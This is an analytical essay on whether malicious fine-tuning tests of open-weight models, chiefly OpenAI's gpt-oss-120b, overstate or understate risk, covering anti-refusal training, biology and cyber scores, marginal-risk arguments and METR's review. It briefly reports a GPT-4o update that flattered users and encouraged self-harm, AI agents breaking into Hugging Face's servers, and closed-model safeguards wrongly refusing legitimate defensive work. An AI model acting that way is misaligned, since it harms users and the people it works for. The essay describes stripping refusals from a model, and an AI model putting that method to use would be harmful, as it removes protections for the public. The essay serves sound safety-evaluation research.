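# Do malicious fine-tuning tests overstate or understate the risk from released model weights?

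## What the test measures and what it is used to predict

A malicious fine-tuning test is a safety test that AI developers run before they publish a model for anyone to download. Evaluators train the model further to make it as capable of harm as they can, then measure what it can do. The developer considers the result when deciding whether to publish. Researchers disagree about whether the test overstates or understates the risk. Some argue that it exaggerates the danger, because few attackers have the evaluators' resources and a real attack takes much more than a high-scoring model. Others argue that it misses much of the danger, because developers cannot withdraw a model once it is published and attackers will have years to improve on the evaluators' work.

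### Why evaluators alter the model before measuring it

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numerical parameters that training adjusts. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers, so they can monitor users' requests and the model's answers, add filters or cut off a customer. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. OpenAI published such a model, gpt-oss-120b, on August 5, 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it has about 117 billion parameters, takes up about 61 gibibytes of storage and fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. OpenAI cannot add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded, or revoke access to them.

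Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on selected material. It usually costs far less than the original training because the model already has general knowledge, and only a habit or a particular skill has to change. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes, and an attacker can use the same technique with material useful for an attack.

An attacker would first want to stop the model from refusing requests. Developers train their models to turn down dangerous requests, and anti-refusal training is further training that makes a model comply with them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this to gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well, and gave high scores to answers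 that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its performance on general benchmarks such as a set of hard science questions.

This is why testing only the released version gives little information about an open-weight model. Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. That can be very misleading. On one of OpenAI's own biology tests, which asks long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss-120b scores 0.0 because it refuses to answer. After anti-refusal training with no biology teaching, it scores 62.5, which shows that the knowledge was already in the weights.

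An attacker can also go beyond removing refusals and try to make the model more capable, by training it on material from the relevant field or by giving it tools. Elicitation is the general term for any effort to bring out what a model can do, whether by training, prompting or tools. Scaffolding is software around the model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or helper agents. OpenAI believes a rigorous assessment of open weights should cover a reasonable range of the modifications a malicious party could feasibly make, including fine-tuning.

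### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b

Every such test needs a threat model, a stated assumption about the attacker's identity, skill, data, money and goal. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, who can collect data on the harmful field and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. They also assumed that this attacker could not train a model of gpt-oss-120b's level from scratch. According to OpenAI, the original training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour. That is also a seven-figure sum, so the second assumption rests more on know-how than on money. The assumed attacker mostly lacks the expertise, the data and the budget for failed runs.

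The evaluators were checking for the "High" capability threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. A model meets this threshold if it could "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". In biology, that means giving novices enough uplift to create known biological threats. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other means they have. In cybersecurity, according to TechInformed's summary of the framework, a "High" model could develop working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems or meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions into enterprise or industrial networks.

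The biology threshold concerns novices, but the evaluators were not novices. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that some of their training data probably took more expertise to assemble than a novice has, and say that this helps them estimate an upper bound on what a novice could gain. Using skilled evaluators also makes sense because a skilled group can alter released weights and publish the resulting derivative model, which a novice can then download without doing the training.

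The team made two specialised versions of the model. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser while reasoning, on a mix of public and internal biology questions. They added a set on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols because, in early experiments, the model lagged furthest behind human experts at this skill. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately weakened program to recover a hidden string. The model had a terminal with standard security tools and a browser, and the team blocked sites that carry the solutions.

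The team then compared the results with those of other models. Three were open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), which the team did not fine-tune. The main closed comparison was OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below "High". In biology, the team used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get from the closed model by tricking it.

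The biology results come mainly from four tests. Tacit Knowledge is a multiple-choice test of know-how that people learn by working in the field. Gryphon Free Response consists of the long-form threat questions on which the released model scored zero. ProtocolQA tests whether a model can find the error in a published laboratory protocol. TroubleshootingBench is similar but uses protocols that scientists wrote from their own work and that are not online. The scores below, in per cent, are from the charts in Wallace and colleagues' paper. The expert scores come from that paper and from OpenAI's model card, which do not calculate them in the same way for every test.

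| Version | Tacit Knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | Troubleshooting-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b as released | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| after anti-refusal training | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| with browsing added | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| with extra biology data added | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| o3, without refusals, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
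| Human experts | 80 | 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

Most of the gain came from the easier and more general steps. Anti-refusal training accounts for 62.5 of the 71.5 points gained on Gryphon Free Response, and browsing accounts for nearly all of the rise on Tacit Knowledge. The extra biology data, which took the most expertise to prepare, added 4.6 points on Gryphon Free Response and less than three on each of the other tests. On ProtocolQA, the kind of task the data was meant to improve, the final model still scores only about half the expert mark. Four further tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, gave similar results. Adding the biology data changed each score by less than two points and lowered three of the four. Wallace and colleagues also attribute most of the improvement in biology to anti-refusal training and the browsing tool.

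The paper's text and chart differ on Tacit Knowledge. In the text, the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b beats o3 by one point on that test and loses on the other three. In the chart, it trails o3 by about a point on Tacit Knowledge as well. The chart is probably right, since OpenAI's model card also names o3 as the highest scorer on that test. The difference matters little, because the paper gives a margin of error of several points on some tests and o3 is ahead overall either way. Scoring below o3 may not be very reassuring, though. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, described o3 as close to the "High" threshold and above the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests OpenAI then used, all but ProtocolQA.

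In cybersecurity the training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level challenges, which the team had held back from training, rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and OpenAI puts the specialised model three points below o3. The harder tests were five cyber ranges, emulated networks in which the model has to chain several steps into a complete operation. There every model scored 0% without hints. (With hints the two documents differ: the paper implies some successes, while the model card reports none.)

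Wallace and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the difference between the two fields. The released model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so anti-refusal training had no refusals to remove, and browsing was useful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, clumsy tool use and giving up on a promising approach too soon. The team tried other forms of elicitation, but none added more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts would help more, but they estimate that reaching 75% on the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each. A well-funded group searching public code for flaws might be able to afford that many, but making them on a live system would tend to expose anyone trying to stay unnoticed.

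OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the findings and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached "High" capability in either field even after this training, and the company released the model.

Comparing a model with o3 was informative in August 2025, but a developer who publishes weights now needs a different baseline. TechInformed reported that OpenAI's score on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max within a few months. By December 2025 the company was warning that its upcoming models would probably reach "High" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Open-weight models have improved too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well on its set of 70 narrow cyber tasks as the best closed models released four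 months earlier.

### Capability and harm

None of these scores measures harm. Most of the biology tests are proxy evaluations, harmless or partial tasks whose scores stand in for a dangerous ability. Wallace and colleagues say that a poor score on the cybersecurity tests is strong evidence that the model lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks on its own, but that a high score does not guarantee "High" capability. They also say that they do not aim to settle how risky the release is, because that judgement also depends on threat models and safeguards.

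People nonetheless draw conclusions about harm from the scores, and so does the team. Eric Wallace, the paper's lead author, said in remarks carried by Infosecurity Magazine that the purpose was to "estimate a rough 'upper bound' on the possible harms from adversaries". The August 2025 abstract ends more cautiously, with the statement that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. In its later abstract, for the ICLR machine-learning conference, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* lists the same findings but ends with the belief that "net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited", so the conclusion is now about the effects of release rather than the model's capabilities.

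So when somebody says that a malicious fine-tuning test overstates or understates the risk, there are two different comparisons they may have in mind.

One comparison is between the capability that evaluators measured and the capability that attackers will eventually get from the same weights. Released weights remain available, so the relevant attacker may be someone who works on them two years later, with training methods and scaffolding that the evaluators did not have. The test understates capability if that person gets more from the weights than the evaluators did, and overstates it if nobody outside a leading laboratory ever gets as much.

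The other comparison is between the harm inferred from the score and the harm that actually follows. Inferring harm from a score requires premises that no benchmark supplies, such as how many people want to cause that harm and how many bottlenecks remain (steps towards harm that still have to be passed whatever the model can do). It also depends on which kind of harm is in question. Absolute risk is the expected harm from a model's release, whatever else is available. Marginal risk is only the harm that the release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss-120b than in its earlier releases. Downstream risk covers everything that people go on to do with the weights and their derivatives.

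A test can err in opposite directions on the two comparisons at once. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Estimate at release | Outcome some years later | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: best score anyone gets from the weights | 28% | 40% | the test understates |
| Harm: serious incidents in ten years | 8 | 2 | the test overstates |

The evaluators in this example missed much of what the model could do. Whoever used their score to forecast harm made a larger error in the opposite direction, perhaps by forgetting that most would-be attackers fail in the laboratory or never start.

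The two errors multiply, which a little notation makes plain. Let $c$ be the measured capability and $C$ the capability that attackers eventually reach. Let $g(x)$ be the harm that the forecaster expects from a capability of $x$, and $h(x)$ the harm that really follows from it. Then

$$\frac{\text{inferred harm}}{\text{actual harm}} = \frac{g(c)}{h(C)} = \frac{g(c)}{h(c)} \times \frac{h(c)}{h(C)}$$

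The first factor on the right is the error in predicting harm from capability. The second is the effect of measuring too little or too much capability. Suppose a capability of 28% would have led to one incident. The forecaster expected eight, so the first factor is 8. Attackers in fact reached 40%, which led to two incidents, so the second factor is ½ and the forecast is four times too high. If attackers had instead reached 80%, and this had led to sixteen incidents, the second factor would be 1/16, and the same forecast, from the same test, would be half the actual number of incidents.

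Much of the disagreement over these tests comes from people addressing different factors in that equation. The objection that hardly any attacker has a seven-figure budget is mostly about harm, though it also concerns capability if nobody ever publishes a derivative model as strong as the evaluators' version. The objection that better scaffolding will come along is about capability. Both objections can be right, but neither settles whether the final forecast is too high or too low, because that depends on the size of both factors.

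The consequences of an error in the test also depend on the result. OpenAI's test placed gpt-oss-120b below the "High" line. If the test understated the danger, OpenAI released a model that it might have held back and cannot now withdraw. If it overstated the danger, the case for release was even stronger than OpenAI thought. For a model that scores above the line, overstatement is the more harmful error, because it could keep a useful model from the public unnecessarily.

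## The case that the tests overstate the risk

People who think these tests overstate the risk mostly accept the scores but dispute what others infer from them. They argue that evaluators have resources few attackers can match, that a capable model removes only some of the obstacles to an attack, and that similar models are already available. Most of them were writing about open-weight models or AI misuse in general rather than malicious fine-tuning tests, and some of their arguments fit a test like OpenAI's better than others.

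### The evaluators' resources

OpenAI trained the malicious versions of gpt-oss-120b with the reinforcement-learning software it uses for its own reasoning models, and it describes that software as "field-leading". It also had the browsing data behind Deep Research, its tool for long web investigations, and biology questions developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. A criminal gang or an extremist cell is unlikely to have any of these resources.

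Whether that makes the test unrealistic depends on which attacker it is meant to represent. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave this unclear, and lists six attributes they should specify before testing: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI's threat model covers technical skill, infrastructure and money fairly well. It doesn't specify a time limit or how large and well organised the group is, so it is hard to estimate how many such groups exist.

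Any group able to repeat OpenAI's fine-tuning may have other routes to the same harm, and so may not need the model. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the research institute RAND, said in an interview with RAND that safeguards on models might stop a lone actor but would not slow a sophisticated state with a bioweapons programme. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly say that motivated adversaries can train their own AI tools. On this view, the groups that would gain most from the model are those that cannot do the fine-tuning.

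The expensive training made very little difference for gpt-oss-120b, which weakens the argument. The specialist biology data added less than five points on any test, and the cybersecurity training brought no clear improvement. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and letting the model browse the web, and neither takes a laboratory's resources. Guerra's team at RAND found that removing safeguards from open-weight models was "pretty trivial and low-cost", and gpt-oss-120b could already use a browser when OpenAI released it. An attacker with a small fraction of OpenAI's resources could therefore get close to OpenAI's result.

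So the evaluators' resources cannot have made this test overstate the risk by much. The objection would be stronger for a model that improved greatly under expensive training, provided that nobody who could afford the training published the resulting model.

### The other steps towards harm

An attacker needs more than a model's answers. Guerra calls getting information out of a model "one small step on what would be a long pathway" to a biological attack. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it, and would face technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan name materials, specialised equipment and tacit know-how as barriers. They want governments to strengthen these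 barriers, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully, because such measures work whether or not the attacker used AI.

Their example from cybersecurity is phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive emails to steal passwords. Writing a persuasive email is harmless in itself, and a model cannot distinguish an email meant for marketing from one meant for fraud. The harm depends on how the attacker uses the email and on whether email filters, browser protections and trained staff stop the attack. A capability score does not measure those defences.

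Some sceptics go further and say that the model contributes almost nothing. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers at the end of August 2025, claimed that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". That was already in dispute, because OpenAI had been treating its ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology since July.

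It does not follow from the length of the path that help with one step is unimportant. Suppose that an attacker has a 20% chance of passing the step that a model helps with, and that the model raises this to 60%. Let $R$ be the chance of passing all the other steps. If the steps are independent, so that passing one says nothing about whether the same attacker will pass another, the overall chance of success is the product of the two, and the model changes it by a factor of

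$$\frac{0.6 \times R}{0.2 \times R} = 3$$

The model triples the chance of success however hard the other steps are, because they cancel out of the ratio. The other steps do determine the absolute increase, which is $0.4 \times R$ and may be tiny.

The result is different if success depends only on the hardest step. This is the case if attackers differ only in general competence and each step requires a minimum level of it. Anyone who can pass the hardest step can then pass all the others, so the overall chance of success equals the chance of passing the hardest step. If only the most competent 4% of attackers can pass that step, they are already among the 20% who can pass an easier one. The model helps another 40% of attackers pass the easier step, but the overall success rate stays at 4% because they all still fail the hardest one.

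The table compares the two models for a four-step attack. The model helps with one step, two others each have a 50% chance of success, and the fourth is the hardest. All the figures are invented.

| Assumption | Chance of passing the hardest step | Overall chance before | Overall chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 4% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Independent steps, with a much harder fourth step | 0.04% | 0.002% | 0.006% |
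| The hardest step alone decides | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The hardest-step assumption gives the highest overall chance of success because it implies that the same capable people pass every step. If the steps were independent, most attackers would fail at least one by chance. A sceptic who relies on the hardest-step assumption can say that the AI model adds nothing, but cannot also multiply the chances of passing each step to show that an attack is nearly impossible.

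Real attacks probably fall somewhere between the two. To express where, take the attackers who could pass all the steps the model doesn't help with, and let $q$ be the share of them who could also pass the remaining step without the model. If the model affects no other step, it can multiply the overall chance of success by at most $1/q$, because at best it gets all of these attackers through. The chance can rise by at most a quarter if $q$ is 0.8, but by as much as fivefold if $q$ is 0.2, so the threefold rise in the independent case is within that second limit.

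The sceptic's argument therefore requires $q$ to be high, meaning that people who can do everything else rarely lack what the model provides. That is plausible for an experienced microbiologist, who already knows the microbiology a chatbot could explain. It is much less plausible for a group that has money, premises and determination but no biologist. The section on biology discusses directly relevant trials, which compared people working in a laboratory with and without AI help.

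Two other conditions have to hold. The step that the test covers must not itself be the hardest one. Wallace and colleagues say that most of their evaluations measure performance on "key bottleneck steps", and if they chose the steps well, the hardest-step model counts against the sceptic. With the other steps at 50%, raising the hardest from 20% to 60% would raise the overall chance from 20% to 50%. The model must also help with only one step. The Gryphon questions cover five stages of creating a biological threat, and if a model made success at each of five independent stages a quarter more likely, the overall chance would again roughly triple. (Answering questions about a stage is of course much easier than carrying it out.)

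A sceptic who gives up the hardest-step model can still argue that tripling a tiny chance leaves it tiny. In the second row of the table, 100 attempts in a decade would lead to an average of 0.002 successful attacks without the AI model and 0.006 with it. That is a sound reply to somebody who expects a disaster soon after a release. But if a successful attack would kill a million people, the difference is 4,000 expected deaths, so the low chance alone does not show that the risk is acceptable. The number of attempts might also change. Guerra asks whether a model could motivate somebody to cause harm, which a benchmark cannot measure.

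### What a release adds to existing models

The marginal-risk argument is about how much risk a release adds compared with keeping the weights private. If an attacker could download an equally useful model from somebody else, the release may add none.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out steps for applying the argument to one kind of misuse at a time. An analyst first specifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, and then establishes how much of this harm occurs without open-weight models and how well existing defences deal with it. The analyst can then look for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis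 incomplete in six. They concluded that these six studies did not show an increase in risk, but not that the studies were wrong.

They also tried the method on two kinds of misuse, and the results show that asking about marginal risk does not automatically favour release. They judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for this long before language models and defenders could use the models too. They judged it to be considerable for sexual images of people made without their consent, because anyone can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, some of these models run on a phone, and there were already real victims.

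Their favourable conclusion about software flaws is now dated. In February 2024 they knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search for such flaws with an open-weight model, and they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. In the later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan still prefer stronger defences to restrictions on models, but they concede that AI might upset that balance and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be "at real risk". They also point out that an attacker, unlike a company, does not have to reorganise before using a new tool. On biology, the 2024 paper found too little research to measure the marginal risk, so it did not show that the risk was low.

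OpenAI relied on this argument when it released gpt-oss-120b. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model, without any special training, scored close to the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b. Kimi K2 roughly matched it on Tacit Knowledge, and all three of the other open-weight models were within the margin of error on Gryphon Free Response. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release added minimal risk.

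The comparison was also biased against gpt-oss-120b, because the team fine-tuned it but not the rival models. The team wrote of the rivals that "we are underestimating their true worst-case capabilities". This makes the new model appear to add more risk than it does.

gpt-oss-120b's own gains give a rough estimate of this bias. The team partly made up for the rivals' refusals on Gryphon Free Response by tricking the models and sampling repeated answers, so the rivals mainly lacked the browsing and the biology data. Together, those two additions raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 9.0 points on Gryphon Free Response, 8.7 on Tacit Knowledge, 5.7 on ProtocolQA and 2.0 on TroubleshootingBench. If Kimi K2 had gained even half as much on Tacit Knowledge, it would probably have overtaken gpt-oss-120b. The sceptics are right that the test's design overstates the risk here.

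TroubleshootingBench, a test of unpublished laboratory protocols, is an exception. Even the original gpt-oss-120b did significantly better on it than the rival models, so its lead did not come from unequal treatment. The release may have added some capability here beyond what the rivals offered, although the fine-tuned model still scored well below the human experts.

Correcting the bias would lower the estimate of gpt-oss-120b's marginal risk but leave the estimate of its absolute risk unchanged. If the rival models were more dangerous than they looked, the existing danger was greater and gpt-oss-120b added less to it.

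An open-weight rival is a more solid baseline than a closed model such as o3, because nobody can withdraw open weights after their release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a developer can make a closed model unavailable very quickly. Releasing an open-weight model may therefore still add risk even if it is no more capable than a closed one.

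Later events gave the sceptics some support. DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss-120b, without presenting comparable evaluations, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. Even if OpenAI had held its model back, attackers would soon have had one about as good. But if every developer reasons this way, each can justify a release by pointing to the others. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection and argues that developers should be agreeing not to build models that pose unacceptable risks, and that comparing themselves with one another works against such an agreement.

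### How small additions accumulate

Even if every developer measures marginal risk correctly, a series of acceptable releases can lead to an unacceptable result. Suppose models become seriously dangerous at a score of 50 and the best open-weight model scores 30. Developers agree to release a model only if it scores at most three points above the best existing one. The first new model scores 33, the next 36, and the seventh 51, which is past the danger level even though every developer followed the rule.

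Wallace and colleagues concede this point and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, in case a series of releases gradually pushes open-weight models to "High" or beyond. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contains the same warning.

The rule fails in the example because the baseline rises with each release. Against a fixed baseline of 30, the seventh model's 21-point gain would be obvious. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from those that include the most dangerous models already available. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which kind they use, according to the same paper, so two companies that both report a small marginal risk may mean different things.

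The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that a moving baseline may allow "risk creep". It regards the choice between them as an open question. The sceptics are right that a developer who holds back alone may prevent very little harm, but that doesn't show that the total risk from all companies is low.

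GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* explains that a new model that merely equals an old one leaves the total risk unchanged only under certain conditions. It adds that accidents, for example, tend to increase with the number of users. Wallace and colleagues mention that models with equal scores may differ in how easily people can fine-tune and run them, or in how often they make things up. A model that fits on one graphics processor could be used by attackers who could not run a larger one with the same score.

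The best answer to the accumulation argument is that the danger level can rise above 50 as defences improve. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how small marginal risks can add up, but also says that stronger defences could keep marginal risk low as models improve. If defences had raised the level to 60 by the seventh release, that release would have been safe. This works only if defences improve at least as fast as the models. Kapoor and Narayanan, who favour this approach, admit that the US government's record of investing in such defences is "underwhelming".

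The accumulation argument is also a reason not to scale back tests for models behind the leading ones. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends only simplified evaluation for open-weight models well below the closed frontier. But when the frontier is dangerous, a model well below it can be too. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models may reach "High" if progress continues at a similar pace.

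### The July 2026 letter

The sceptical position has wide support in the technology industry. On July 24, 2026, companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published an open letter urging American policymakers not to prohibit open weights (Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). CBS News reported more than 70 signatories (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*), and Willison reported 235 by August 2 (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Axios reported that Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, while Anthropic did not sign (*Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026).

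The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They do not discuss malicious fine-tuning tests. Their main argument about safety is that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and study attacks, and that a broad community can find and fix problems that a single company would miss. If they are right, a test that measures only attackers' gains omits a benefit that should lower the estimate of harm.

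Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open-weight models, provides at least one good example of this benefit. When OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, it used open-weight models to investigate. CBS News reported that the safeguards on leading closed models had blocked its attempts to reverse-engineer the attack because they misclassified the work as an attack.

One incident does not show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter in an Anthropic post. He agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition in at least some uses. He did not agree that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers or makes safeguards easier to develop: "It seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true." Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells closed models, and many of the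 signatories sell chips, hosting or services to people who use open ones.

The signatories also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This standard is reasonable for frequent harms, such as the sexual images that Kapoor and colleagues examined, where the evidence accumulated quickly. It is much harder to apply to rare disasters. In the first row of the table above, the model triples an attacker's chance of success from 0.2% to 0.6%. If there were 20 independent attempts over several years, the chance of no successful attack would be about 96% without the model and 89% with it. Several years without a successful attack would therefore be likely whether or not the model had tripled the risk, and policymakers waiting for a demonstrated harm would have almost no evidence to go on.

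## The case that the tests understate the risk

If a few years without a disaster reveal little about rare harms, policymakers have to rely heavily on what evaluators find before a release. People who think the tests understate the risk doubt that evaluators find enough. A developer makes one attempt to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, working to a deadline and with a particular attacker in mind. Once the weights are public, anyone can keep trying for as long as the model is worth using. OpenAI's own researchers listed several methods they had not tried.

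### One test against years of attempts

A developer who finds a problem in a closed model can go back to an earlier version. OpenAI did so in April 2025, after outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If OpenAI discovered a dangerous ability in that model, it could stop distributing the weights, but existing copies would still work.

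Unlike an error in testing a closed model, an error in testing an open-weight model still matters after somebody notices it, for as long as people use the weights. This is a reason to publish in stages, because a developer can release the weights later but can't take them back. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives GLM-5.3 as an example. Vetted security partners evaluated that model in controlled settings, broader access followed, and the full weights came out only after the safety evaluations were complete. Staging lets more people look for what the developer missed while the developer can still act on it.

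The danger from an old release fades somewhat as better open-weight models appear, since attackers will tend to switch to those. That limits how long an error in a test matters, but this is not very reassuring if the newer models are more dangerous.

The number of attempts matters too, and a simple calculation shows how much. Suppose that outsiders make $n$ independent efforts to get the most out of a model, and that their scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The developer's own test scored $k$ standard deviations above the average effort (the standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their average). If $\Phi(k)$ is the share of efforts that score below the developer's test, the chance that at least one effort beats it is

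$$1 - \Phi(k)^n$$

If the developer's test is two standard deviations above the average, a single outsider has only a 2.3% chance of doing better, since $\Phi(2)$ is about 0.977. But with 30 outsiders, the chance that at least one does better is $1 - 0.977^{30}$, or about one half.

| Developer's test, in standard deviations above the average effort | Chance that one effort beats it | Efforts needed for an even chance | Chance that at least one of 1,000 efforts beats it |
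|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | about 30 | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | about 510 | 74% |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | about 21,900 | 3% |

Sceptics can fairly reply that OpenAI's test probably belongs near the bottom of this table. Most people who alter a model want to remove its refusals or adapt it to ordinary uses, and few have reinforcement-learning software like OpenAI's. At four standard deviations, 30 efforts have only a 0.1% chance of beating the developer's result, and even 1,000 efforts would probably all fall short.

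People also copy one another's methods, so their efforts are not independent. If 1,000 people use only ten recipes, and everyone who uses the same recipe gets about the same score, there are in effect only ten independent efforts. With the test at two standard deviations above the mean, the chance that at least one effort beats it falls from nearly 100% to 21%.

The risk also depends on how far the best outside effort gets. The best of 1,000 efforts lies on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If one standard deviation is five points on some benchmark and the developer's test is two standard deviations above the mean, the best outsider beats the developer by about six points. Six more points would have put the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b past the expert mark on Tacit Knowledge, where it was about four points short, but not on ProtocolQA, where it was about 26 points short.

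The limit may be lower still, because all the efforts start from the same weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that "fine-tuning rarely alters the underlying model capabilities". On that view, fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model can already do. If the base model limits scores to three points above the developer's, a million efforts cannot gain more than three points, even if the bell curve predicts a larger gain.

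These replies weaken the argument from numbers but don't defeat it, for two reasons. The first is that a single bell curve describes the outsiders badly. Thousands of hobbyists may have no real chance of matching a leading laboratory, while a handful of companies and research groups come close. Suppose the serious groups' efforts average just one standard deviation below the developer's test. Each group then has a 16% chance of beating it, and with four such groups there is an even chance that at least one will. The number of groups close to the developer's level matters far more than the number of downloads. Very few groups may be that close for the largest models, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise, as the framework points out. gpt-oss-120b fits on one graphics processor, so more groups can work with it.

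The average effort also improves over time. If better training methods and tools raise everyone's results by one standard deviation, a test result that was four standard deviations above the average is now only three above it. The number of efforts needed for an even chance that at least one beats the test then drops from about 21,900 to 510. Another rise of one standard deviation reduces it to 30. Copying helps attackers because a good method soon becomes everyone's starting point.

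Better tools can also increase the most that people can do with a released model. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model trained to be ignorant of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a document containing the answer. Somebody who combines the weights with a search engine and other software is therefore not fully limited by what the weights contain. The many-efforts argument is strongest as a claim about years of improvement by a few capable groups. Its strength depends on how large the gains after release are, which a later section examines.

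### Attackers outside the threat model

OpenAI asked outside reviewers to check its method before the release, and METR published an account of its part in October 2025. OpenAI limited the reviewers to suggesting better elicitation or further evaluations that were relevant to catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. It did not ask METR whether to release the weights. The reviewers began with an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and results from fine-tuning a different model, OpenAI's o4-mini.

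METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted. METR's table adds up to eight, probably because METR considers its request for clear risk criteria only partly met. OpenAI did fairly well on elicitation, adopting five of the seven recommendations, including all four urgent ones. It did less on further evaluations, adopting two of the six. OpenAI explained some of its refusals in the model card. One recommendation it refused was to give the model several attempts in every evaluation and keep the best one. Partial experiments had led OpenAI to expect little gain from this.

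The 14-day limit excluded any reviewer suggestion that would have taken three months, such as collecting a large new set of laboratory data, but an attacker can take that long. The limit didn't apply to the rest of the test, and a company needs some limit if it is ever to release anything.

The one request from METR that OpenAI never fully met was for clear criteria for a "High" rating, such as which expert scores a model would have to exceed. OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgement and that, for biology and chemistry, it has "internal pre-registered thresholds", fixed in advance. It did not share the thresholds or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how much an underestimate would matter. If a "High" rating requires beating the experts on ProtocolQA, gpt-oss-120b was well short of it, and a later gain of six points would not change its rating. If a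 good enough result on the other tests would suffice, the model may have been close to "High".

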